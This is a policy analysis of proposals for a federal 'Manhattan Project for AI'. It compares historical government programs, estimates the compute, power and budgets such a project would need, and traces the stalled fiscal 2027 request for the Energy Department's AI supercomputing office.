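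On June 26, 2000, Venter and Francis Collins, the head of NIH's genome institute, joined President Bill Clinton at the White House to announce that both sides had a draft. They published separately in February 2001. The race was officially a tie, but the two sides had not competed on quite equal terms, because the public centers released new sequence within a day and Celera used it. Celera's paper combined its own fragments with public data equivalent to almost three more readings of the genome. Leaders of the public project argued that Celera's assembly depended on that data, which Celera's scientists disputed. The public project completed its sequence in April 2003. Celera had planned to sell access to its database, but that was difficult when a similar one was free, and it turned to developing drugs.

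A government can thus keep up with a well-funded company and keep the result public, at least under the conditions of 1998. The public project had already spent eight years making maps and training staff, its rival's parent company was willing to sell it the best machines, and each side spent only a few hundred million dollars. In frontier AI, the companies have the experienced teams and most of the suitable chips, and Anthropic alone spends roughly $27 billion a year on research compute, more than federal officials could raise by reallocating grants.

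Even in 2000, private money could arrive much faster than public money. Celera raised more than $900 million in a single share sale that March, over twice the American public project's budget for the year. The money did not give Celera a lasting lead, partly because the draft genome was nearly done and the public data was free. A frontier AI developer that raised an equivalent sum could spend it on the next, larger model.

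### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was faster than the other three, mainly because the government did not try to build its own vaccine organization. The Trump administration announced it on May 15, 2020, aiming to have the first doses by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former pharmaceutical executive, and Gustave Perna, an Army general, led the joint office of the Department of Health and Human Services and the Defense Department that ran it.

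Congress had already provided most of the initial money. The emergency laws it passed that spring, the largest of them in March, were worth trillions of dollars and included almost $10 billion for this work. Hospitals were full and much of the economy was shut when Congress approved the money. The program's total commitments grew to about $18 billion by the fall.

The program backed several companies because nobody knew which vaccines would work. It also paid for factories and production while trials were still going on, accepting that some doses might have to be thrown away. The main agreements looked like this:

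| Company | Agreement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderna | up to $483 million for development (April 2020); $1.5 billion for 100 million doses (August) | US authorization on December 18, 2020 |
| AstraZeneca | up to $1.2 billion for development and 300 million doses (May) | no US authorization |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion for development and 100 million doses (July) | US authorization in July 2022 |
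| Pfizer | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable on delivery after authorization (July) | US authorization on December 11, 2020 |

Moderna's first award came a month before the program's official start. Pfizer paid for its own development, but the government had agreed to buy doses at $19.50 each. If the vaccine had failed, the government would have owed Pfizer nothing under that agreement. The government used other transaction agreements for several deals and priority ratings under the Defense Production Act to get manufacturers scarce supplies.

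The seven months do not include years of earlier research, much of it federally funded, on coronaviruses and on the RNA technology that Pfizer and Moderna used. Still, the government got what it wanted very quickly, and the companies' scientists did not have to become federal employees. The government chose the objective and took on much of the financial risk, while the companies kept control of their staff and most of the technology.

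This is the most practical model for a government that wants a particular AI system and doesn't mind who builds it. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposed using it to produce an AI that could make AI research ten times faster, and was "certain" it would work within a year. The history doesn't support that much confidence. Vaccine makers had a well-defined product and a regulator that could judge it by clinical trials, yet two of the four companies in the table still had no American authorization a year later.

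A guaranteed purchase would also influence AI developers less than it influenced vaccine companies in 2020. Moderna had never brought a product to market, so a federal order mattered a great deal to it. Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as Operation Warp Speed committed in all of 2020. An order of the same size would still interest Anthropic, but the company would not need one to justify building its next model.

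### Could contractors supply the talent again?

People who favor a federal AI project can fairly object that none of these programs relied on civil servants for most of its work. The government got DuPont's engineers by hiring DuPont. It could get the people who train frontier models by hiring their employers, and so pay their normal salaries instead of those on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a CSIS paper by Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, makes a version of this case. It notes that the Army built and protected the wartime sites so that scientists could do their research, and suggests that the Army could do similar work for AI companies.

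The objection is right about pay, but contractors in the 1940s had less reason to refuse. DuPont was already overloaded when the Army approached it, but largely with other war orders, which the government could prioritize. An AI company's engineers are busy with its next model and its paying customers. If it moved its best people to a federal project, it would risk falling behind its competitors in a business worth tens of billions of dollars a year. DuPont could give up its patents and take a one-dollar fee because it didn't want to be in the bomb business, whereas AI developers want to stay in the AI business.

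Stine's report also covers federal research into energy technology, on which the government spent $118 billion, in 2008 dollars, between 1974 and 2008. That is almost as much as the Manhattan Project and Apollo together, yet people generally regard the energy research as less successful. Stine attributes this partly to the fact that the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, while new energy technology had to succeed with private buyers. The energy program also had several goals that sometimes conflicted. A federal AI system for weapons design or codebreaking would have a government customer and a fairly clear purpose. A general-purpose model meant to stay ahead of the companies would face constant comparison with products that millions of people already use.

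A war or a serious national emergency could change the companies' minds, or lead Congress to compel them. Otherwise, the government would have to offer enough money and compute to make federal work more attractive than the companies' own. If it succeeded, a federal program might well produce the most capable model, but the same few companies would still employ the people who made it. If the government chose a new contractor to avoid depending on those companies, that contractor would have to recruit their staff.

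## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI, and what the money would buy

Most proposals for a federal AI project would have researchers at private AI companies do the work. They differ more over who would pay. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

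### Who would pay, staff and run it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading developers would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the researchers might become government employees but expected something closer to defense contracting, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the developers and the cloud companies. Taxpayers would cover much of the cost, the companies' researchers would staff the project, and national security officials would make the final decisions.

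Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also argued that the alternatives were worse. As of December 2026, two years before his forecast period ends, the leading developers are still separate companies, and Congress has appropriated nothing near trillions for AI.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. Its top recommendation, which Berg and Ho quote, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission wanted the executive branch to have money and multiyear authority to contract with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. Congress would therefore be paying for work done by the companies' staff. The commission didn't specify a budget or an agency to run the program.

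*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written for the AI and national security firm Gladstone AI after interviews with more than 100 specialists, gives a much more detailed plan. It would make the Energy Department responsible for the project because of the department's experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security, but would limit it to high-level supervision and a few matters such as security. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists interviewed, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Frontier AI changes quickly, and a developer has to commit staff and money before it knows what will work. The companies would therefore run the technical side as partners.

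Harris and Harris also think the government could hardly pay for the whole project. Analysts expected hyperscalers to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, which Harris and Harris put at almost 20 percent of the federal spending that Congress sets each year. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend about $740 billion in 2026, or roughly 40 percent of that federal spending. Under Harris and Harris's plan, private investors would keep funding AI development in return for profits from any model the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the models, which investors have little reason to support. Harris and Harris want Congress to provide "no-year" money, which doesn't expire, so that a continuing resolution doesn't freeze the project every fall.

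The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed something closer to a rival program. Its memo *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* recommends several parallel "moonshots," including a large AI cluster on a military base, with a general in charge. A national infrastructure bank would attract private capital for later construction. The memo calls the cost affordable but gives no figure. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, so the government could afford several only if it spent as it would in an emergency.

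### What $244 billion a year would buy

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power a national project could assemble. They assumed that the government would start the project and control private developers' compute, and that total investment in the project's compute would match the peak share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project or on NASA during the Apollo era. They also assumed political support. Their investment total includes private money, so it isn't an estimate of what Congress would have to appropriate.

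At the GDP they used, those shares came to $122 billion and $244 billion a year. They assumed three years of investment at the larger figure, or $732 billion in total.

About 80 percent of the money, or $195 billion a year, would buy hardware. In 2025 a dollar bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, so the first year's chips could perform about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations per second. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year, so three years of purchases would provide about four times as much computing as the first year's alone (1 + 1.3 + 1.69). The total would be 1.7 × 10²² operations per second, equivalent to about 17 million H100 chips.

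Chips work about twice as fast if they use 8-bit numbers instead of the more precise 16-bit numbers behind these figures. On the other hand, training runs achieve only about 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

1.7 × 10²² × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The Manhattan Project's share of GDP would buy half as much, about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

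Berg and Ho compared this with what American companies were likely to buy anyway. Extrapolating from Nvidia's sales, they expected American spending on AI hardware to average around $230 billion a year. A single project that controlled all those chips would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They estimated that it could reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a 100-day run, but with the same 40 percent utilization and 8-bit numbers as before, the total would be about 1.8 × 10²⁹. That is close to their overall estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion much.

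A run of that size would be about 10,000 times larger than the one that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. It would also be about 400 times larger than the biggest run on record, which Epoch AI estimates used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4. Developers disclose little about their newest models, however. Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could bring training runs of this size forward by about two years.

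They attribute about one of those two years to consolidation alone. They estimate that combining private compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have, even if power supplies grew no faster than usual. About half of the acceleration therefore comes from controlling chips that private companies would have bought anyway, and the government would not get that half by giving a new federal laboratory $244 billion a year and leaving the companies alone.

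### The power requirement

Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They consider this manageable because energy companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to speed up equipment orders.

The 7.4-gigawatt figure looks too low. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 29 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, but even if efficiency improved by 40 percent a year for two more years, as Berg and Ho assume, and the project used only the improved chips, it would still need around 15 gigawatts.

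The difference seems to come from the 40 percent utilization rate, which their notes list among the assumptions about power. They apparently reduced the electricity in proportion, but a chip that performs 40 percent of its theoretical maximum number of operations still draws much more than 40 percent of its maximum power. Without that reduction, their estimate would be about 18 gigawatts.

At Van Nieuwerburgh's data center cost of $41 billion per gigawatt, $732 billion would build almost 18 gigawatts of AI campuses. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, they would hold about 16 million H100-equivalents, close to the 17 million in the budget calculation. This also supports the estimate of how much compute the money would buy, but supplying the power would be considerably harder than Berg and Ho expected.

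The new gas plants would cover only about half of the requirement, even if no other customer needed their power. Power plants larger than three gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build. The government could spread the chips over many sites, but this would make a single training run harder. It could instead requisition electricity from existing plants, though Berg and Ho note that other plants would then have to make up the shortfall for local customers.

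### The same budget in 2026

Private spending has since grown so much that an Apollo-sized budget no longer looks exceptional. The four companies plan capital expenditure of up to about $740 billion, which is 2.4 percent of the GDP figure that Berg and Ho used. That is three times NASA's peak share and six times the Manhattan Project's.

The $740 billion covers spending worldwide. Epoch AI uses roughly 70 percent as the American share of hyperscalers' capex, which would put American spending at about $520 billion. Goldman Sachs, which counts AI investment more broadly, puts the American total for 2026 at just under $600 billion. The table uses a GDP of about $31.8 trillion, the somewhat larger figure implied by the Congressional Budget Office's forecast for fiscal 2026.

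| | Annual amount | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to today's economy | $127 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at its peak, scaled to today's economy | $254 billion | 0.8% |
| Four companies' planned 2026 capex, worldwide | about $740 billion | 2.3% |
| The American part of that capex, at 70 percent | about $520 billion | 1.6% |
| American AI investment in 2026, by Goldman Sachs' estimate | just under $600 billion | 1.9% |

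Even the American part is about twice NASA's peak share. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports a consensus forecast for hyperscalers' capex of about 3 percent of GDP each year from 2027 to 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that building all the data centers now in the pipeline would take an average of 3.6 percent of GDP from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the canal, railroad, electrification or highway booms took. Both forecasts could be far too high if AI companies' revenue falls.

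In 2025, an Apollo-sized budget could have bought roughly all the AI hardware that Berg and Ho expected American companies to buy. In 2026, the same share of GDP is less than half of American AI investment, so it would not put the government ahead of private industry as a whole.

But much of the private money doesn't go to frontier research. If the four companies' spending followed the worldwide pattern in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), less than half of it, or at most $370 billion, would be for frontier developers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and Anthropic used more than two thirds in the first half of 2026. At those shares, roughly $185 billion to $250 billion of this year's planned capex would support research and training at all frontier developers combined.

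That is close to the $254 billion Apollo-sized budget. The estimate is crude, because it applies a worldwide share to four companies and OpenAI and Anthropic have probably increased their part of the total this year. But it suggests that the federal government would need to spend roughly that much to match what the industry invests in frontier research, and considerably more to exceed it.

### Against a single developer

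A rival program would only need to outdo the best developer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. An Apollo-sized budget is five times that. But OpenAI mostly rents its compute, so it is fairer to compare what each side's data centers cost to build.

Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI will have five to six gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 a year earlier. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the added capacity would cost its owners about $130 billion to $170 billion. A Manhattan-sized budget of $127 billion would fall slightly short of that one-year investment in a single developer's capacity, while an Apollo-sized budget would comfortably exceed it.

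That advantage could be gone by 2027. OpenAI forecasts internally that its capacity will be in the low double digits of gigawatts that year. If that means 12 gigawatts, its suppliers would have to add six or seven gigawatts in one year, at a cost of $250 billion to $290 billion.

If Congress provided an Apollo-sized budget of $254 billion for 2027, the government could not turn it into working data centers within the year. If it could, it would have about six gigawatts, all for research and training. OpenAI would have about the same amount for research if it reached 12 gigawatts and still used half of its compute to serve customers.

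The program would still have more computing power than any single private site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Over 100 days with 8-bit numbers, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of what Berg and Ho calculated for $732 billion. But their program would have begun buying in 2025. One that began in 2027 would have to compete with whatever Microsoft and others had built by 2029.

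An Apollo-sized federal program would also push up prices. Rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 percent this year by May, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. The program would be a larger buyer than either, unless it took over orders that companies had already placed. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they leave this effect out.

The government's position might improve if it kept spending for long enough. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute, which they can't do forever. Once that share stops rising, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if total AI capital spending more than doubled annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, private expansion will have to slow. Congress could keep a program going for reasons other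 than profit, as it did with nuclear weapons. If the program survived until 2030, the companies might be easier to catch than they are now, although the program would have spent several years behind them.

### What consolidation would add

Consolidation avoids having to buy chips in a tight market. The five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates had a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year, so a combined project would be about 11 months ahead of it in compute. The newer data support Berg and Ho's estimate that consolidation is worth about a year.

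To use all those chips for research, the project would have to stop serving the developers' customers. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, and the revenue from them helps pay for the chips. If the project kept serving customers, it would still have several times more compute for research than any one developer, but much less than the combined total. The government would also have to deal with the cloud companies, because taking over OpenAI or Anthropic would mostly give it contracts to rent chips. Five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

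More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in November 2026 the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index came from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Our latest work*). Berg and Ho also warn that scaling up takes preliminary experiments and trial runs that more money can't shorten much. Their calculation doesn't include the researchers who would design those experiments.

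### The argument over feasibility

Critics often begin with those researchers. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, points out that the leading people, intellectual property and investment in AI are all in the private sector, unlike in the Manhattan Project. The historian Adam Tooze makes a related argument in *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"* (2026), a *Financial Times* column that the newspaper *Al Bayan* published in Arabic. He argues that the atomic bomb came from state industrial policy, which then supported decades of government-funded university research. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, after research budgets had moved from the public to the private sector, and its developers now depend on Wall Street for money.

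Aschenbrenner accepts that private companies are better at building AI products. He still expects the state to take charge, because he thinks no startup could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and none should control something so powerful. This reasonably answers the claim that a federal project will never happen. But it is a reason for the government to take control of the companies' work, and doesn't show that officials could build a better laboratory without them.

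Security requirements would also make staffing harder. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier developers are Chinese nationals, and treat this as a serious espionage risk. A project that excluded Chinese nationals would have to recruit from a smaller pool than its private competitors, or lose many of the people it had gained through consolidation.

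In the *Lawfare* article *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) oppose a secret military program but want a large civilian one. They argue that secrecy would damage public trust, and that a country benefits from AI mainly by using it widely. Their Apollo-style program would pay for education, public services, energy, safety research, shared data, and technical approaches that companies neglect. The government could realistically lead in some of those neglected areas, because it wouldn't have to outspend companies on work they already do.

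Some advocates put the annual cost of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at about $100 billion in today's terms, and say that training one model could cost that much by 2027. If so, a program with that annual budget would have to choose between matching the companies on a single model and doing nearly everything else these advocates propose.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (*War on the Rocks*, 2026), Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs time to deal with AI's dangers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect, because the head of an AI company can decide to release a dangerous model much as a president can decide alone to launch nuclear weapons. But anyone can use a model once a company has released it, which was never true of the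 bomb. A federal project might therefore build the best model and still be unable to control the technology as the government controlled atomic weapons in 1945.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether the race to build the best AI is worth winning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose benefits took decades to spread because organizations had to change how they worked. On this view, a country with a slightly better model would gain little unless its businesses and agencies could use it well. The United States could presumably afford a national project, but if they are right, it would get much less from it than a decisive weapon.

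Aschenbrenner expects the opposite. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, because superintelligence would design new weapons and speed up its own improvement. If he is right, even trillions of dollars might be worth spending, while Narayanan and Kapoor's view would make a crash program hard to justify. The commercial evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown much faster this year than the comparison with electricity would suggest, but at an annualized $105 billion by the end of August, it was only about 0.3 percent of GDP. Revenue is also weak evidence of what a better model would be worth in a war.

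People who expect a state project often cite Covid when others doubt that Congress would fund one. Aschenbrenner recalls that American officials were still dismissing the danger of the virus in early March 2020, and that within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. He expects a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities to have a similar effect. Covid is a good precedent for Congress approving the money, but most of that money went to support for households and businesses, which the Treasury could pay out quickly. An AI program would need chips, power and secure buildings, which take longer to obtain.

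Harris and Harris also think Congress might approve unprecedented funding after AI had shown abilities plainly comparable to weapons of mass destruction, but they expect it would then be too late to start a reasonably secure project. They therefore want construction of a secure, gigawatt-scale site to begin earlier, when Congress has much less reason to pay for it.

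## The fiscal 2027 request for AI supercomputers: how long federal money takes

The Trump administration has asked Congress to pay for AI supercomputers, though on a far smaller scale than any proposed Manhattan Project for AI. On April 3, 2026, it requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum at the Department of Energy. By December 7, eight months later and more than nine weeks into fiscal 2027, Congress had not provided the money.

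### Old hydrogen money for new computers

The department created the office in late 2025, as Zhang reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026). The $1.2 billion would help run three AI supercomputers at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, upgrade the sites that house them, and support research on quantum computers.

The 2021 infrastructure law set aside $8 billion for regional hubs that would produce and use hydrogen fuel. The administration proposed moving $1.2 billion of the unspent part to the AI office rather than asking for new money, so the sum didn't count toward the department's budget total. The Congressional Research Service lists this transfer beside a second one from the same law, of $3.5 billion, to keep older power plants open and add new capacity. Using old money made the AI office appear to cost less, but Congress had to agree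 both to fund the office and to take the money from hydrogen.

The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes the $1.2 billion as money reallocated from the Office of Science, which pays for most of the department's basic research. Zhang and the Congressional Research Service both trace it to the infrastructure law, and they are probably right. The confusion is understandable because the same budget would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion. If Congress had accepted the whole plan, the department's science offices would have received slightly more in total than in 2026, with much less for biology, climate and materials research and much more for AI.

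The department's main scientific computing program received $1.12 billion in fiscal 2026. It runs large supercomputers open to outside researchers and funds work in mathematics, computer science and networking. The AI office would have roughly doubled federal spending of this kind, although the department's nuclear weapons agency also buys its own supercomputers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends as much on compute in 11 days as the scientific computing program receives in a year.

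### What the House did

The House Appropriations Committee decided fairly quickly. Its energy and water subcommittee took up a bill on May 15, and the full committee did so on May 20, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of FY27 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies* (2026). The bill had no money for the AI office. It raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than the president requested, and gave the existing scientific computing program an extra $59 million, about 5% of what the administration had requested for the AI office.

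The committee did support the Genesis Mission, the department's effort to speed up science with AI, which the new office would coordinate. But it wanted more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists. The committee was also skeptical of new offices in general. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill* counts six new offices or accounts in the president's budget. The committee funded only two, which mostly hold existing programs under new names.

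The committee's bill would revoke $2.8 billion of the infrastructure money, partly from the office that holds the hydrogen funds. Congress had also covered $1.7 billion of the fiscal 2026 bill by reassigning money from earlier years, according to the American Public Power Association. So appropriators were willing to take back old energy money, but they did not want to give it to this office.

### Eight months without a decision

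The House scheduled debate on the bill for late June (Picon, *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills*, 2026). The Senate was further behind, with its appropriators still stuck on their full-year bills in late July (Picon, *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate*, 2026).

By then, the House no longer expected to finish its spending bills on time. In July, more than two months before the fiscal year began, it passed a continuing resolution lasting until December 4, according to CBS News' *House passes short-term bill to punt government funding fight past midterm elections* (2026). The final version, which the House cleared on September 1, lasts until December 11, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). It has been in effect since October 1.

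The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its draft energy and water bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. The two chambers still had to agree on one text. If senators insist on money for the AI office, they will have to persuade the House, whose bill omits it.

In November Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate committee, told reporters, "I'm not hearing anybody talking about actually getting the appropriation bills done." He expected another stopgap, lasting until February or March. The administration suggested March 31 (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). On December 7 senators were preparing a large year-end package that would fund the government into early 2027, while House leaders preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, 2026). If the two chambers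 don't agree by the deadline, federal agencies will have their third funding lapse of the year.

Delays like this year's are common, and Congress last finished all its appropriations on time for fiscal 1997. Fiscal 2026 began on October 1, 2025, with no appropriations, and much of the government shut down until November 12. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency furloughed about 1,400 employees. A stopgap followed, and President Trump signed the department's full-year appropriation on January 23, 2026 (House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026)), 114 days into the fiscal year. For fiscal 2025, Congress passed a yearlong continuing resolution instead of a regular energy and water bill.

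### What a stopgap forbids

The standard language in a continuing resolution bars agencies from starting any project or activity that had no funding the year before. It also requires them to avoid large early commitments that would limit Congress's choices in the final bill. The Defense Department also cannot start producing a new weapon or speed up production of an existing one.

The fiscal 2026 act appropriated no money for the Office of AI and Quantum and didn't let the department move hydrogen money there. The office therefore can't receive its $1.2 billion under the stopgap. Officials can still write plans and negotiate with suppliers, and the department can pay for related work from other accounts if the work fits those accounts' purposes.

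Existing programs are in a much better position. At last year's rate, the scientific computing program can spend about $220 million between October 1 and December 11. On October 8, a week after the stopgap took effect, the department announced $159 million in new Genesis Mission awards (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). Officials therefore have a reason to run new work through existing programs, but other researchers may then lose funding. In Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

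Congress can also write exceptions, called anomalies, into a continuing resolution. A one-sentence anomaly could let the AI office start spending the hydrogen money. The White House has sent Congress a list of additions it wants in the next continuing resolution. Trapnell names extra defense funds, the Golden Dome missile defense program and firefighting among them. The list contains other items, but AI supercomputers are evidently not at the top.

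The restrictions would be a bigger problem for a program trying to keep up with frontier developers, because it would need to grow very fast and a continuing resolution would hold it to the previous year's spending. Suppose Congress gave it $40 billion one year and intended to give it $80 billion the next. Six months under a continuing resolution would provide about $20 billion, half of what the program needed for that period. It could not safely promise a chip supplier the other half until Congress passed the full appropriation, whereas a frontier developer in the same position would already have signed the contract.

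### The same months at the companies

Companies also have budgets and approvals, but the people requesting money are much closer to those who can grant it. A hyperscaler's executives propose a level of capex, its board approves it, and the company usually updates its forecast for investors with each quarter's results. Between the president's request and December 7, the hyperscalers reported quarterly results three times, in late April, late July and late October, and they could also place orders between those reports.

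| Months of 2026 | The $1.2 billion request | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April to June | April 3: the president makes the request. May 20: the House committee considers a bill without it. | Raises $65 billion in a May funding round |
| July to September | Late July: Senate appropriators are stuck. September 1: the House clears the stopgap. | Buys $5.0 billion of extra compute under short-term commitments |
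| October to December 7 | October 1: the fiscal year begins under the stopgap. November 12: the Senate committee publishes its draft. December 7: Congress has no agreement on what follows. | Adds $6.8 billion to its Google cloud commitment in a week; completes a share sale of about $93.5 billion |

The third-quarter purchases are the most useful comparison. When Anthropic ran short of compute, it spent more than four times the AI office's request within the same quarter. A federal official could rarely do that, even if they thought the compute was worth the high price.

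At this year's planned rate, the four largest cloud companies spend $1.2 billion on capex about every 14 hours.

Delay also makes the requested sum smaller relative to private spending. Anthropic's compute expense averaged about $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026, so $1.2 billion equaled 27 percent of one quarter's expense. By the third quarter, it equaled only 12 percent. Chips provide more computing per dollar over time, but they don't improve nearly fast enough to make up for this.

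A fair comparison with the government's whole process has to include the time a company waits for chips, buildings and power after it signs an order. Much of this year's capex pays for projects that the cloud companies chose earlier. The department has also found ways to begin before Congress funds the office, and the laboratories expected to install two of the three supercomputers during 2026. Still, a federal program usually has to wait for Congress before it can order chips or arrange for power.

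### When Congress moves fast

On February 24, 2020, the White House asked for $2.5 billion to respond to the new coronavirus. Congress provided $8.3 billion, and the president signed the law 11 days after the request. Senate leaders introduced a far larger relief bill on March 19. The Senate passed it 96 to 0, and it became law on March 27 as the CARES Act, worth about $2.2 trillion.

The money also moved quickly. The act created a small-business loan program that opened on April 3 and had committed all of its $349 billion by April 16. Banks already knew many of the borrowers and could process the loans.

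Reconciliation is a better guide to what Congress might do for AI without an emergency. In 2025 the House adopted the necessary budget resolution on April 10, and the president signed the resulting law on July 4. The law included about $150 billion for defense. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency received $3.9 billion, which it can use through fiscal 2029.

| Measure | Start and signature | Time taken | Amount |
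| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First coronavirus supplemental | February 24 to March 6, 2020 | 11 days | $8.3 billion |
| CARES Act | March 19 to March 27, 2020 | 8 days | about $2.2 trillion |
| 2025 reconciliation law, defense part | April 10 to July 4, 2025 | 85 days | about $150 billion |
| Office of AI and Quantum request | April 3, 2026, still undecided on December 7 | 248 days so far | $1.2 billion |

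AI got little of the 2025 money. The Energy Department received $150 million to prepare its scientific data and develop AI models for research with the national laboratories and companies. The nuclear weapons agency's share included $115 million for AI, and the military's Cyber Command received $250 million to expand its AI work. These sums total $515 million, less than half of what the administration later requested for the AI office.

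One advantage of such a law over an annual appropriation is that an agency can keep using the money during a shutdown or a stopgap, because Congress has already provided it. But the money also expires, and the $150 million for scientific AI was available only until September 30, 2026, the day before the current stopgap took effect.

The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 includes nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time spending outside the annual bills. Senators put the money in the regular bill so that the funding would be "stable, sustainable, and predictable," according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *DEFENSE, 2027*. Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense subcommittee, said in a Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) statement that deterring America's adversaries was "a project bigger than one-time surges of cash." Frontier AI also needs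 more than one-time funding. A reconciliation law could pay for a large cluster but not for its necessary successors, and experienced researchers might not join a program that they expected to end.

### Capacity, priority or procedure

The government can afford the $1.2 billion request. Kapila estimates in *Five Takeaways for the Energy Sector* that Congress distributes about $1.9 trillion a year through annual appropriations, and the request is about 0.06 percent of that. The government could also afford to match a leading developer's spending on compute. Anthropic now spends about $40 billion a year on compute, while the Senate's defense bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion, including $47.2 billion for additional munitions. The bill is not law, but senators are evidently willing to spend on this scale when they consider something urgent.

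Procedure explains why the AI office could not begin work with its own money on October 1, but not why the House committee left the office out of its bill in May, when it was already cancelling infrastructure money. The committee had other priorities. For the second year running, the president proposed a deep cut to the Office of Science, and appropriators refused. The fiscal 2026 act gave the Office of Science $1.3 billion more than the administration wanted, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. This year an amendment to cut the House bill's science funding to the president's level failed on a voice vote, after the Republican chairman of the energy and water subcommittee spoke strongly against it.

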